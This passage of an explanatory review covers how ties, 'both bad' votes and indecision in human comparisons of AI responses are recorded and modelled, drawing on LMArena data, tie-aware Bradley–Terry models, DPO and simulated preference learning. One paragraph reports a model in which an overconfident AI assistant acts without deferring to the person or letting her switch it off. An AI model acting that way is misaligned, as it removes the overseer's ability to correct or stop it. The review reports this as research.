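Asking people for reasons in an interview may prompt them to think of some they would not otherwise have used, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their choices. Keswani and colleagues also note that some participants described the policy they would recommend instead of explaining how they had made their own choices.

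### Asking people how conflicted they feel

A simpler approach is to ask people to rate their conflict after each judgment. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) reports three studies that used this method, with 100, 80 and 284 participants. Participants judged whether it was right to kill one person to save others, on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right". They then rated how much conflict they had felt, from none to high.

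The researchers varied how strongly each case favoured killing. In the weakest case, a person could save five swimmers from sharks by pushing a bystander with a nosebleed into the water. In a stronger case, the victim was about to throw a grenade at five people. In another, the victim was already dying of a virus and would infect 100,000 people.

People who answered "totally wrong" or "totally right" reported less conflict than those who gave an answer in between. The grenade and virus cases also produced less conflict than the more balanced ones. The shark case seemed to as well, but the difference was not statistically significant. Conflict also varied with people's views. Those who approved of killing felt more conflict than others in the shark case and less in the strongest cases.

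In a survey with a coin flip, ratings of how conflicted people feel could help to separate those who choose the flip calmly from those who choose it in anguish. Response times are a poor substitute, because they correlated only weakly with reported conflict (0.28) in the one study that measured both. Some people who answered "totally right" took a long time without reporting more conflict.

Rosas and colleagues varied conflict and the balance of reasons together, so they could not test how conflicted people feel when there are strong reasons but one side clearly wins. Each participant also judged each case only once, so the study could not show whether someone who reported high conflict over the sharks would have answered differently on another day.

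## What ties and abstentions record in comparisons of AI outputs

A vote between two AI responses can be ambiguous. On the website LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types in a question, reads responses from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) describes a visitor to Search Arena, the site's version for models that search the web, who typed only "Potatoes". One response covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The visitor voted for the response about cooking. They may have wanted to cook potatoes, or they may have found neither response better and picked one anyway.

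### The answers people can give

The instructions on the site, now called Arena, leave voters much freedom. *How It Works* asks them to "Choose your preferred response". Under the name LMArena, the site has also told visitors that they may find two responses tied, or find that both "aren't up to your standards". Search Arena accordingly offered four answers: A wins, B wins, a tie between good responses and a tie between bad ones.

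Researchers can also ask for a graded preference or let people abstain. Each answer can have several causes:

| Answer | What it can stand for |
|---|---|
| "A" or "B", with nothing else allowed | A preference, a random pick between equal or incomparable responses, or a choice that leaves the person torn |
| A graded preference, such as "A is slightly better" | A small difference in quality, or a large advantage that a large drawback nearly cancels |
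| "Tie" | Equality, near-equality, incomparability, or strong reasons on both sides |
| "Both bad" | Neither response is good enough, though one may still be better |
| "Unsure" | Too little knowledge to judge, an inability to rank the responses, or strong reasons on both sides |
| Skipping the question | Any of the above, or boredom |

A "both bad" vote rates both answers as poor without really comparing them. Someone who asks for the safe dose of a medicine and gets two wrong answers, one far more dangerous than the other, may vote "both bad" despite having a strong preference. Older leaderboard code, which a user quotes in the forum post *Human level representation?*, nevertheless scored "tie" and "both bad" the same way, as half a win for each model.

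Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that human preference datasets seldom let people answer that they are indifferent, because that answer seems to convey nothing useful about either response. Their notation allows indifference but defines it as preferring neither response, so someone who finds two responses incomparable also counts as indifferent between them.

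### How often people declare a tie

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues analysed 5,103 Search Arena battles in which each model gave a single response. People declared a tie in 20.5% of them and voted "both bad" in another 11.4%. The researchers had the AI model GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good response should contain, about 12 per question, and scored each response by how many it included. When people declared a tie, the two scores usually differed by close to zero. This suggests that many ties reflect similar content, although in roughly two thirds of all ties one response led by more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

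*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports tie rates for pairs of models instead of single battles. Among pairs with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% among closely matched pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the battles that had a winner. Across all these pairs, the tie rate correlated at −0.575 with the size of the winning margin, so closeness accounts for about a third of the variation in tie rates. The 21.1% figure may rest on very few pairs, since only six of the 34 in Lee's main analysis were that closely matched.

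The natural conclusion is that people declare ties when two models are equally good. Rating systems make the same assumption. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, model A's expected score against model B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

After each battle, A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score, and K sets the size of the step. If A is rated 1,200 and B 1,000, then E is 0.76. With K = 10, a draw lowers A's rating by 2.6 points and raises B's by the same amount.

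Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether adjusting ratings after draws helps. They ran four rating systems on about 160,000 battles from three datasets, in which 30–40% of battles were draws, and had each system predict every result before updating the ratings. When draws left the ratings unchanged, prediction accuracy rose by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% of its original value, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of battles at random had almost no effect. Draws could still contain some information about equality that these systems use badly, for instance by moving the ratings too far.

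The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other questions ended in a draw, about 48% of the easiest would. This makes sense because when two models both name the right capital city, the visitor has little to choose between, even if one model is much stronger on harder questions.

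The difference in unit explains part of the disagreement with Lee. Suppose closely matched models tie in 20% of their battles, other models tie in 10%, and each kind of pair makes up half of all battles. Closely matched models then tie twice as often, but four out of five of their battles still have a winner, and whether the models are closely matched explains only about 2% of the variation in whether a single battle ends in a tie.

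This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, ties are twice as common between closely matched models. Tang and colleagues should have seen such a pattern when they grouped battles by the gap between the models' ratings, but the chance of a draw was about the same at every gap except the widest tenth, where it was only 4–11% lower.

The two studies may also have counted different answers. On Search Arena, "tie" and "both bad" together make up 31.9% of votes, which fits the 30–40% that Tang and colleagues report, whereas Lee's median looks more like ties alone. If people answer "both bad" equally often however close the models are, including those votes would weaken the link between ties and closeness but not remove it. If another 12% of battles of each kind ended in "both bad", the rates in the example would be 32% and 22%. The rest of the discrepancy may come from the choice of models,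 or from measuring closeness by overall ratings instead of head-to-head results. Either way, a single tie is weak evidence that two models are equally strong.

An even record between two models doesn't show that anyone was indifferent either. If one model wins every battle about programming and the other wins every battle about cooking, they can have an even record without a single tie. Two models may also look equal because there are too few votes to detect a difference. Lee calculates that a researcher needs about 2.63/δ² votes, excluding ties, for a 90% chance of detecting a difference, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a model that wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06, so the researcher needs about 730 votes.

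### Disagreement between people is not inconsistency

These figures don't show whether a person who declares a tie today would do so again tomorrow, and LMArena's data are poorly suited to finding out. Among the pairs of models that Lee examined for repeated questions, more than 99.9% of the questions for a given pair had only one vote. Researchers can calculate how consistently people chose when they judged the same kidney patients over two weeks, but they can't do this for LMArena's voters. The data also don't include voters' reasons for declaring a tie.

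Some other datasets collect several people's judgments of the same responses, but these measure agreement between people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements purely to mistakes. In one example from MultiPref, someone asked for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response went straight to the recipes and the other began with a friendly introduction. Two raters chose different responses, though each may have been quite sure of their choice.

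HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean of several raters' scores, which hid their disagreements. It later added the individual scores, but researchers would still need to ask the same raters again to find out how stable each person's view is.

### Whether a tie means indifference

Xu and colleagues object to treating ties as noise. They interpret a tie as "legitimate indifference" and argue that when several raters choose "tie", they share that indifference. They also suggest that many ties may indicate that people don't care about the difference between responses, while sharply divided votes indicate a trade-off between values.

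This is a reasonable way to read many ties. The finding about easy and objective questions supports it, and Tang and colleagues also found that the most subjective questions were more likely than others to produce a winner. If most ties came from incomparability, one might expect the opposite, because responses to subjective questions can differ in more ways. But people who can't rank two poems may vote for whichever they like at that moment, and their indecision would then not be recorded as a tie.

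In the same passage, Xu and colleagues say that some options are incomparable and others roughly equivalent. A single "tie" answer cannot record that difference. Someone who calls the two responses about potatoes a tie may find them equally useful, or may think that a history and a set of cooking tips cannot be ranked. A person who is torn between values may also choose "tie", in which case some of the hardest trade-offs would look like indifference.

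Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" answer alongside "equally good" would solve the problem, because it presupposes that people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty. Incommensurability is not an everyday concept, and applying it takes careful philosophical work. Asking only experts would avoid this difficulty, but a small group of experts would not represent the public and would lack democratic legitimacy. Ordinary choices can't replace these judgments, because someone may pick Lisbon over Barcelona arbitrarily or come to prefer it only by deliberating.

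Wang gives no data on how people would use an "incommensurable" answer. In experiments that offered extra answers, many of Gerasimou's participants ticked both bundles on some menus and postponed on others, but Duffy and Smith's participants often named a line when they were only guessing. So people would probably use an "incommensurable" answer, but they might use it too inconsistently for a researcher to take it at face value.

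Buyl and colleagues try to separate conflict from indifference without relying on the rater. They had the AI model GPT-4o judge which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured, or whether there was no clear difference. A pair counts as a conflict if at least two principles favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor" but worse at referring people to experts. A pair counts as indifference if no principle favours either response. In two datasets about safety, 15–20% of pairs were conflicts.

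This method identifies pairs in which each response has something in its favour, but it doesn't measure how much. Wang objects that such a conflict does not make options incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake each have an advantage that the other lacks, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The method might be more useful combined with a tie option. If people declared most of their ties on pairs where no principle favours either response, that would support the view that ties mean indifference, while many ties on pairs where principles conflict would count against it.

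### How forced answers can look irrational

Without a tie option, a person who cannot rank two responses still has to choose one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this forced choice can make a rational person look irrational. If she picks at random between incomparable responses, she will sometimes reverse her choice, and an AI system designed on the assumption that her preferences are complete will treat the reversals as errors.

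Suppose a rater reads two responses about potatoes, one on their history and one on cooking them, and finds them incomparable. A researcher then corrects a wrong date in the history response. The rater prefers the corrected version to the original, but still can't rank it against the cooking response. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference, she will reverse herself half the time when the researcher repeats one of those comparisons. A quarter of the time, her answers to the three possible comparisons will also form a cycle, in which she chooses the corrected history over the original, the original over the cooking response, and the cooking response over the corrected history.

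An indifferent rater would never complete the circle because, as in the small-improvement test, the correction would settle her choice in favour of history.

A tie option would stop the reversals, but it would not necessarily make her look rational. Benavoli and colleagues include negative transitivity among their conditions for a person with complete preferences, which means that if she prefers x to y, then for any other option z, she must prefer x to z or z to y. Our rater prefers the corrected history to the original and declares a tie between each of them and cooking. She breaks this rule every time, whereas under forced choice she gives circular answers only a quarter of the time. The violation disappears only if the analyst stops assuming that a tie means indifference.

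Outputs of nearly equal value could produce the same ties. Benavoli and colleagues model this case separately and use the term "proper" incomparability only for a person with several utility functions that disagree. In both models, forcing the person to choose can create apparent mistakes.

Mistaking indecision for error matters in Benavoli and colleagues' model of an AI assistant that learns a person's preferences from her choices. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her and let her decide whether to allow the action or switch it off. They prove that the assistant will always be willing to defer to a fully rational person. If her choices contain errors, it will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. An assistant that mistakes her indecision for error and is too sure of its own estimate may therefore act without asking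 her.

The argument depends on how she picks. If she always chose the response on the left when she could not rank two responses, and their positions never changed, she would appear perfectly consistent. Incomparability also doesn't explain every odd answer. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs where at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, human raters chose the unfavoured response in 28.9% of these pairs. Carelessness, very small differences, considerations outside the 21 principles or mistakes by GPT-4o seem more likely explanations than a clash of values.

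### AI systems as raters

Developers often use AI systems to compare responses because this costs less than paying people. These systems can declare ties if their instructions allow it, but they may do so far less often than people. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's latest model, to judge the Search Arena battles and let it answer "tie", including when both responses were poor. It did so in only 4.25% of battles, whereas people had voted "tie" or "both bad" in 31.9%.

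GPT-4.1 also rarely declared ties where people did. When people chose a winner, it agreed with them about 66% of the time and chose the other response about 32%, which leaves about 2% for ties. Combined with the overall tie rate, these figures imply that GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only about one in ten of the battles where people chose no winner. A developer who used it to label the whole dataset would therefore record a preference in most of the battles where the human voter expressed none. Newer models may behave differently.

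Xu and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this. When developers combine several raters' answers into one label, a model receives the same reward for a decisive choice whether the raters agreed or were divided. They note that AI judging systems also often require a single winner even when people's preferences differ.

A developer might instead look at the probabilities behind an AI rater's answer and treat an even split between A and B as a sign that the comparison is hard. Wang points out that equality and uncertainty can also produce an even split, so the probabilities, like a person's choice frequencies, don't show what caused it.

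Hosseini, Khanna and Wang's *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether AI models can identify comparisons that stated preferences do not settle. The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B. Given a person's ranking of individual items, the models had to infer how that person would rank bundles of them. They did not have to rate responses themselves.

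Suppose a person ranks four items a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Her ranking doesn't show whether she prefers a and d together to b and c together, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. The correct answer to which bundle she prefers is that there isn't enough information, since she may have a preference she hasn't stated. On almost every such pair, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item, usually without saying that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle contained only one item and the alternative contained 20.

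The models made different mistakes when the person had compared only some of the individual items. To find out whether she prefers one item to another, a model has to look for a chain of stated preferences that connects them. Gemini and Claude tended to name a preference when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when a chain existed. An AI rater that often reports incomparability therefore isn't necessarily better at recognising it.

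Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On the incomplete rankings of items, it made Gemini better at recognising undecidable pairs, but it also led Claude to choose that answer when the stated preferences were enough to decide. Letting the models write and run code did not help with the bundles. They wrote their assumption about the best item into the program, and every answer was still wrong.

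## Models that learn from indecision

Many developers who let people answer "tie" or "I can't decide" throw those answers away. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024, for example, it dropped pairs of responses that were similar in quality. Statistical models that keep such answers have existed since the 1960s, and in July 2026 two groups of researchers published models that treat indifference and conflict as different answers.

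### Ties as small differences

The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 to allow for ties. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences and so have no real preference to express. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the formulas. If A has score a and B has score b, then

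P(person prefers A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + νeᵇ)

P(person prefers B) = eᵇ / (eᵇ + νeᵃ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The number ν is at least 1, and its logarithm is the threshold of perception. When ν = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose A's score is 2 higher than B's and ν = 3. Since e² is about 7.39, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3), or 71%. The chance that she prefers B is 1 / (1 + 3 × 7.39), or 4%. That leaves 25% for a tie.

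Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. He wanted the odds of preferring A to B to stay at eᵃ to eᵇ, as in Bradley–Terry, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of a preference. This gives

P(person prefers A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 2ν√(eᵃeᵇ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(eᵃeᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 2ν√(eᵃeᵇ)).

With ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's, equally good options tie half the time in both:

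| A's lead in score | Prefers A (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Rao–Kupper) | Prefers A (Davidson) | Tie (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

Papers define ν differently, so it helps to check the formula before reusing a published value. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which uses both models to rank AI systems, writes Davidson's tie term with ν instead of 2ν. In that version, equal options tie only a third of the time when ν is 1.

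If a developer discards ties and Davidson's model is correct, the remaining answers still follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the developer loses information but does not bias the scores. The remaining answers exaggerate the gap if Rao and Kupper's model is correct. In the example with a lead of 2, people who name a winner favour A by about 16 to 1, whereas Bradley–Terry would give odds of 7.39 to 1.

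Both models make a tie most likely when the scores are equal. If d is the difference between the scores, the chance of a tie is (ν² − 1) / (1 + ν² + ν(eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ)) in Rao and Kupper's model and 2ν / (2ν + e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) in Davidson's. Both denominators are smallest when d = 0. Every tie therefore counts as evidence that the options are close in value. If Una calls law and music a tie because she cannot rank them, either model will pull their scores together, just as it would for a tie between two kettles.

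*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) loosens this assumption by giving each pair of chatbots its own value of ν. It reports that a single value cannot describe how often different pairs tie. With 100 chatbots there are 4,950 pairs, so it also offers a reduced version that can use as few as one tie parameter per chatbot. Two unequal chatbots can then tie more often than two equal ones. But a high value shows only that a pair ties unusually often, which could be because both chatbots give the same correct answers or because they write in styles that people find hard to rank.

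### Training language models on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested whether tied pairs are useful for training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model is to produce it than before training. It then uses Bradley–Terry to push the preferred response's score above the other's.

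For translation from Chinese and French into English, the researchers had a model translate each sentence 32 times and ranked the results with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations of a sentence as a clear pair, and the two closest in quality as a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they first trained a model on all the available pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each post as tied.

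Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. Replacing Bradley–Terry with either tie model and labelling the pairs as ties avoided this decline. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model, which developers often want.

The models trained with ties were also better at recognising them. The researchers tested this on new Chinese–English translations, using Rao and Kupper's formula to classify each pair. The figures are for the training setting that gave the best results:

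| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% |

A model trained only on pairs in which one translation was clearly better usually gave one of two near-identical translations a probability close to 100% of being better. Its training data included no pairs for which a less extreme probability was correct.

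These experiments used small models that are now several generations old. The researchers also created the ties themselves, by choosing responses with similar scores, so the data fitted the assumption that a tie means near-equality. Ties declared by people could be different. Suppose a patient asks about a diagnosis, and a rater is torn between a complete answer that would frighten the patient and a kind one that leaves out the risks. If she declares a tie, training pulls the two scores together, and the model should keep producing the two kinds of answer in about the same proportion as before and get no signal that the case is hard.

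Later work has applied the same idea to graded answers. Developers who collect ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" have often set the distance between grades by hand. Meta, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. This method matched or beat hand-set margins across several benchmarks, and it predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time.

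The probabilistic version of their model is the same as Rao and Kupper's when it has one boundary on each side of zero, at equal distances. Raters choose the middle answer when they find two responses approximately equal or are unsure which is better, and the model treats both cases as a small difference in score. It therefore treats someone who is unsure because both responses have large advantages the same as someone who sees no difference.

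### Conflict between objectives

Drago and colleagues give incomparability an answer of its own. They ask an expert to compare two courses of action, such as two ways of driving a car, and let her answer that she prefers A, prefers B, is indifferent or finds them incomparable. Each option has a separate score on every objective, for instance speed and safety. Her possible answers then compete as follows:

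- "I prefer A" gets half the sum of A's leads on the objectives, and "I prefer B" gets the same number with the opposite sign.
- "I am indifferent" gets a constant, α.
- "They are incomparable" gets γ√n × (standard deviation of A's leads) + β, where n is the number of objectives and γ and β are constants.

The chance of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all four. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, three pairs might come out like this:

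| A's lead on speed | A's lead on safety | Prefers A | Prefers B | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 2 | −2 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

If the expert simply added up the objectives, Bradley–Terry would give 50% for both of the last two pairs. The standard deviation distinguishes them because it is zero when A's lead is the same on every objective and large when A is ahead on some objectives and behind on others.

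This makes the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex loss function, whose bowl-like shape would guarantee a single lowest level. Roughly, this is because "incomparable" has to be likely both when A leads by 2 on speed and trails by 2 on safety and when the reverse is true, but "indifferent" has to be more likely halfway between, where the options tie on both. A fitting procedure may therefore settle on different scores depending on where it starts.

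### Separate tallies for each side

Flanigan and Si developed their model for people who help to design a decision rule, such as a policy for allocating kidneys. It has five steps:

1. A person has several priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting her family. Each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. For a given question, each priority has a gap between −1 and 1. A positive gap favours A and a negative one favours B.
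3. The tally for A is the sum of weight × gap over the priorities that favour A. The tally for B is the same sum over those that favour B, ignoring the minus signs.
4. The sum of the two tallies, r, measures how much is at stake. The difference between them, κ, measures how far the reasons favour A.
5. If r is below a threshold τᵣ, the person is indifferent. Otherwise, she is in conflict if the size of κ is less than τ_κ × r, and has a preference if it is not.

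Suppose she has two priorities, each with a weight of 0.5, and both thresholds are 0.25. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, using the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations:

| Gaps | Tally for A | Tally for B | Sum | Difference | State | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Conflict | 50% |
| 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifference | 50% |
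| 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Prefers A | 73% |
| 1 and −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Conflict | 73% |

In the first row, the difference is 0, and she would need a difference of at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to have a preference. In the second row, the sum of 0.05 is well below 0.25, so she is indifferent whatever the difference. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it predicts the same choice probabilities in both cases. The last two rows also have the same difference, 0.1, which is enough to decide a minor question but not a grave one.

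Flanigan and Si allow for some noise in her answers. When the stakes are above the threshold, the formula is Rao and Kupper's, with a threshold that grows in proportion to the sum of the tallies. In the first row, she would report a conflict 76% of the time and choose each option 12% of the time.

The model's "indifference" is broader than strict indifference. In the second row, the gap in A's favour would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.45 before she preferred A, so the term also covers near-equality. In the first row, no improvement on the priority that favours A would make her prefer A, because A's tally would have to reach 0.67 and a priority with a weight of 0.5 can contribute at most 0.5.

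Her resistance to improvements in the first row looks like incomparability, although the tallies in that row are equal. Flanigan and Si use a single symbol for "conflict or incomparability", so their model does not distinguish conflict from incomparability.

### When undecided people have to answer

Flanigan and Si used simulated people to see what happens when a researcher accepts only "A" or "B". Each person had to say which of two candidates should receive something, such as a kidney. The candidates differed on five features, each of which had a fixed weight for that person. A learning program, built on the assumption that answers follow Bradley–Terry, selected the questions with the highest expected information about the weights. Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 and repeated the test with 40 randomly drawn sets of weights.

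When the simulated people really did answer as Bradley–Terry predicts, the program recovered their weights almost perfectly. The researchers then had undecided people answer in three other ways. The error in the learned weights rose to between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible. The effect on decisions varied more. The program used the weights it had learned to choose among five candidates, and the table gives the loss by the person's own standards. The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap:

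| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that favours either side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because a program can misjudge the weights and still usually pick the right candidate. A developer who needs good recommendations most of the time might therefore tolerate forced answers, but one whose program allocates kidneys would have more reason to worry about the worst case.

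Only the first kind of person would look inconsistent if a researcher repeated the questions that the person was undecided on. The other two kinds would answer those questions the same way every time, so their choice consistency would be 100%. High consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a person had decided. The program learned the wrong weights from these two kinds of people too. In 38 of 40 runs, it gave too much weight to the top priority of people who fell back on that priority. In 35 of 40 runs with people who favoured candidates like themselves, it shifted weight towards their own features.

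### Letting people say they are undecided

In a further set of simulations, people could report indifference and conflict as separate answers. Flanigan and Si compared a program that used these reports with one that discarded them, and with a third that forced people to choose and received answers that followed Bradley–Terry. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

| Method | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
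|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards reports of indecision | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The program that used the reports got its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person. It did almost as well when it had to learn the thresholds along with the weights. The forced-choice program did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

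A program can learn a lot from a report of conflict. Suppose it doesn't know how a person weights her two priorities, and it asks her the question with gaps of 0.8 and −0.8. If she reports a conflict and there is no noise, the weight of her first priority must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, which rules out three quarters of the possible values. If she had to choose and said "A", the program could conclude only that the weight was probably above 0.5.

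Discarding her report loses this information and also biases what is left, because the remaining questions are the ones she found easy. With both thresholds at 0.6, the program that discarded reports had an error of 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 for the one that used them. This should concern developers who routinely drop ties, though at these thresholds the simulated people were undecided far more often than real people seem to be. Even with thresholds of 0.4, someone who cares about only one feature would be indifferent on 64% of randomly chosen pairs, whereas McElfresh and colleagues' participants flipped a coin in about 30% of their answers.

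### One "undecided" answer or two

Flanigan and Si also tested a version in which people could say only that they were undecided, without saying whether they were indifferent or in conflict. The program learned almost exactly as fast.

The likely reason is that the program already had the features of both candidates. When the gaps are 0.8 and −0.8, the tallies sum to 0.8 whatever the weights, so a person who says she is undecided must be in conflict. When the gaps are 0.05 and −0.05, the tallies always sum to 0.05, so she must be indifferent. The program could often infer which she meant, so a separate answer would have added little information.

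A developer who compares AI responses has no such list of features, so if a rater says she is undecided between two poems, the developer can't calculate how strong her reasons were on each side. The finding is a good argument for a single "undecided" button in surveys about patients with known characteristics, but a much weaker one for comparisons of poems, where a second button might provide information the developer couldn't get otherwise.

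Separate answers may also matter for reasons other than speed. Flanigan and Si argue that forcing an answer misrepresents how much authority it has, because the record looks the same whether the person found the question clear, trivial or agonising. In their model, conflict over a single question carries over to whole decision rules, provided each priority can be used to judge a case without reference to other cases. If a person is in conflict about which of two patients should get a kidney, she is also in conflict about two policies that differ only in how they treat that pair.

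Suppose a hospital asks a panel to choose between two such policies, and one member votes for the first. If she was indifferent, the others can adopt the second without overriding anything she cares about. If she was conflicted, adopting either policy means going against a strong reason of hers. Flanigan and Si suggest that a group has room to compromise where people are indifferent, and that the moral difficulty lies where they are conflicted. If she had only answered "undecided", the panel would know that she had no firm view, but not whether she was indifferent or conflicted.

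### What the simulations assume

The simulated people knew their own state of mind and reported it accurately, apart from some noise. To see whether real people might be able to do this, Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 interviews about kidney patients by Keswani and colleagues. They coded each of the 60 comparisons by hand and with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, looking for five signs of indecision:

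- saying that the choice was difficult
- changing one's mind in mid-sentence
- going back and forth at length between the patients
- hedging before naming a choice
- expressing discomfort at having to choose.

Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three comparisons.

This makes it plausible that people are often undecided when they name a patient. It is weaker evidence that they could report their state accurately. The criteria include phrases such as "I guess" and "probably", which many people use out of habit, and an interviewer who asks for reasons encourages people to go back and forth. The signs also do not distinguish conflict from indifference, since a person might hedge in either state.

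In the simulations, an indifferent person always said so, but in Duffy and Smith's experiment, participants seldom asked for the coin toss even when they were guessing. Flanigan and Si worry about the opposite problem, that people might overuse the "undecided" button to save effort. In either case, a program that assumed people always report indecision accurately would estimate the weights incorrectly.

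Inattention could make a torn rater report indifference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a hurried rater as registering only a fraction of the difference between two options. If she registered a quarter of each gap in the first of the worked cases, the gaps of 0.8 and −0.8 would shrink to 0.2 and −0.2. The sum of the tallies would then be 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25, and she would report indifference about a question she would have been torn over if she had read it properly. Collecting more answers is a poor remedy, because the information in each answer is proportional to the square of her attention. A rater who is half as attentive has to answer four times as many questions to provide the same information.

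The learning program also chose its own questions to get a mixture of decisive and undecided answers. Flanigan and Si note that reports of indecision may be less useful when the questions are random, as they largely are on a site where visitors type whatever they like.

The assumption that the program knows the relevant features may become easier to meet. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had an AI model compare pairs of texts, list how they differed and judge which was stronger on each point. A statistical model then combined these judgments into a score for each text on each feature. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the features the researchers had built into them. Such scores could provide the gaps that Flanigan and Si's model requires, but they would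 describe the differences an AI model lists, which may not be the ones a human rater cares about.

Comparisons of two candidates can't capture some priorities, however many features the program is given. Suppose a woman has to say whether each of two grants should go to Ann or Ben, and she cares mainly about sharing them equally. She will choose Ann for the first grant if she assumes Ben will get the second, and Ben if she assumes Ann will. Her answers look inconsistent, although she is neither indifferent nor torn and knows she wants each of them to get one grant.

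Flanigan and Si prove that no set of such questions can reveal how much weight the woman gives to equal sharing. If she also has a slight wish to favour Ann, her cousin, a standard learning program will detect only that wish. It will recommend giving Ann both grants, which is nearly the worst outcome by the woman's own standards.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words before they compare anything, and adding to the list whenever they mention a new one in an explanation. The program would then use the comparisons only to work out how much each priority matters. Someone still has to translate a phrase such as "share things fairly" into a formula, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the person who said it may not know which formula she meant. They have not yet tried the procedure with real people.
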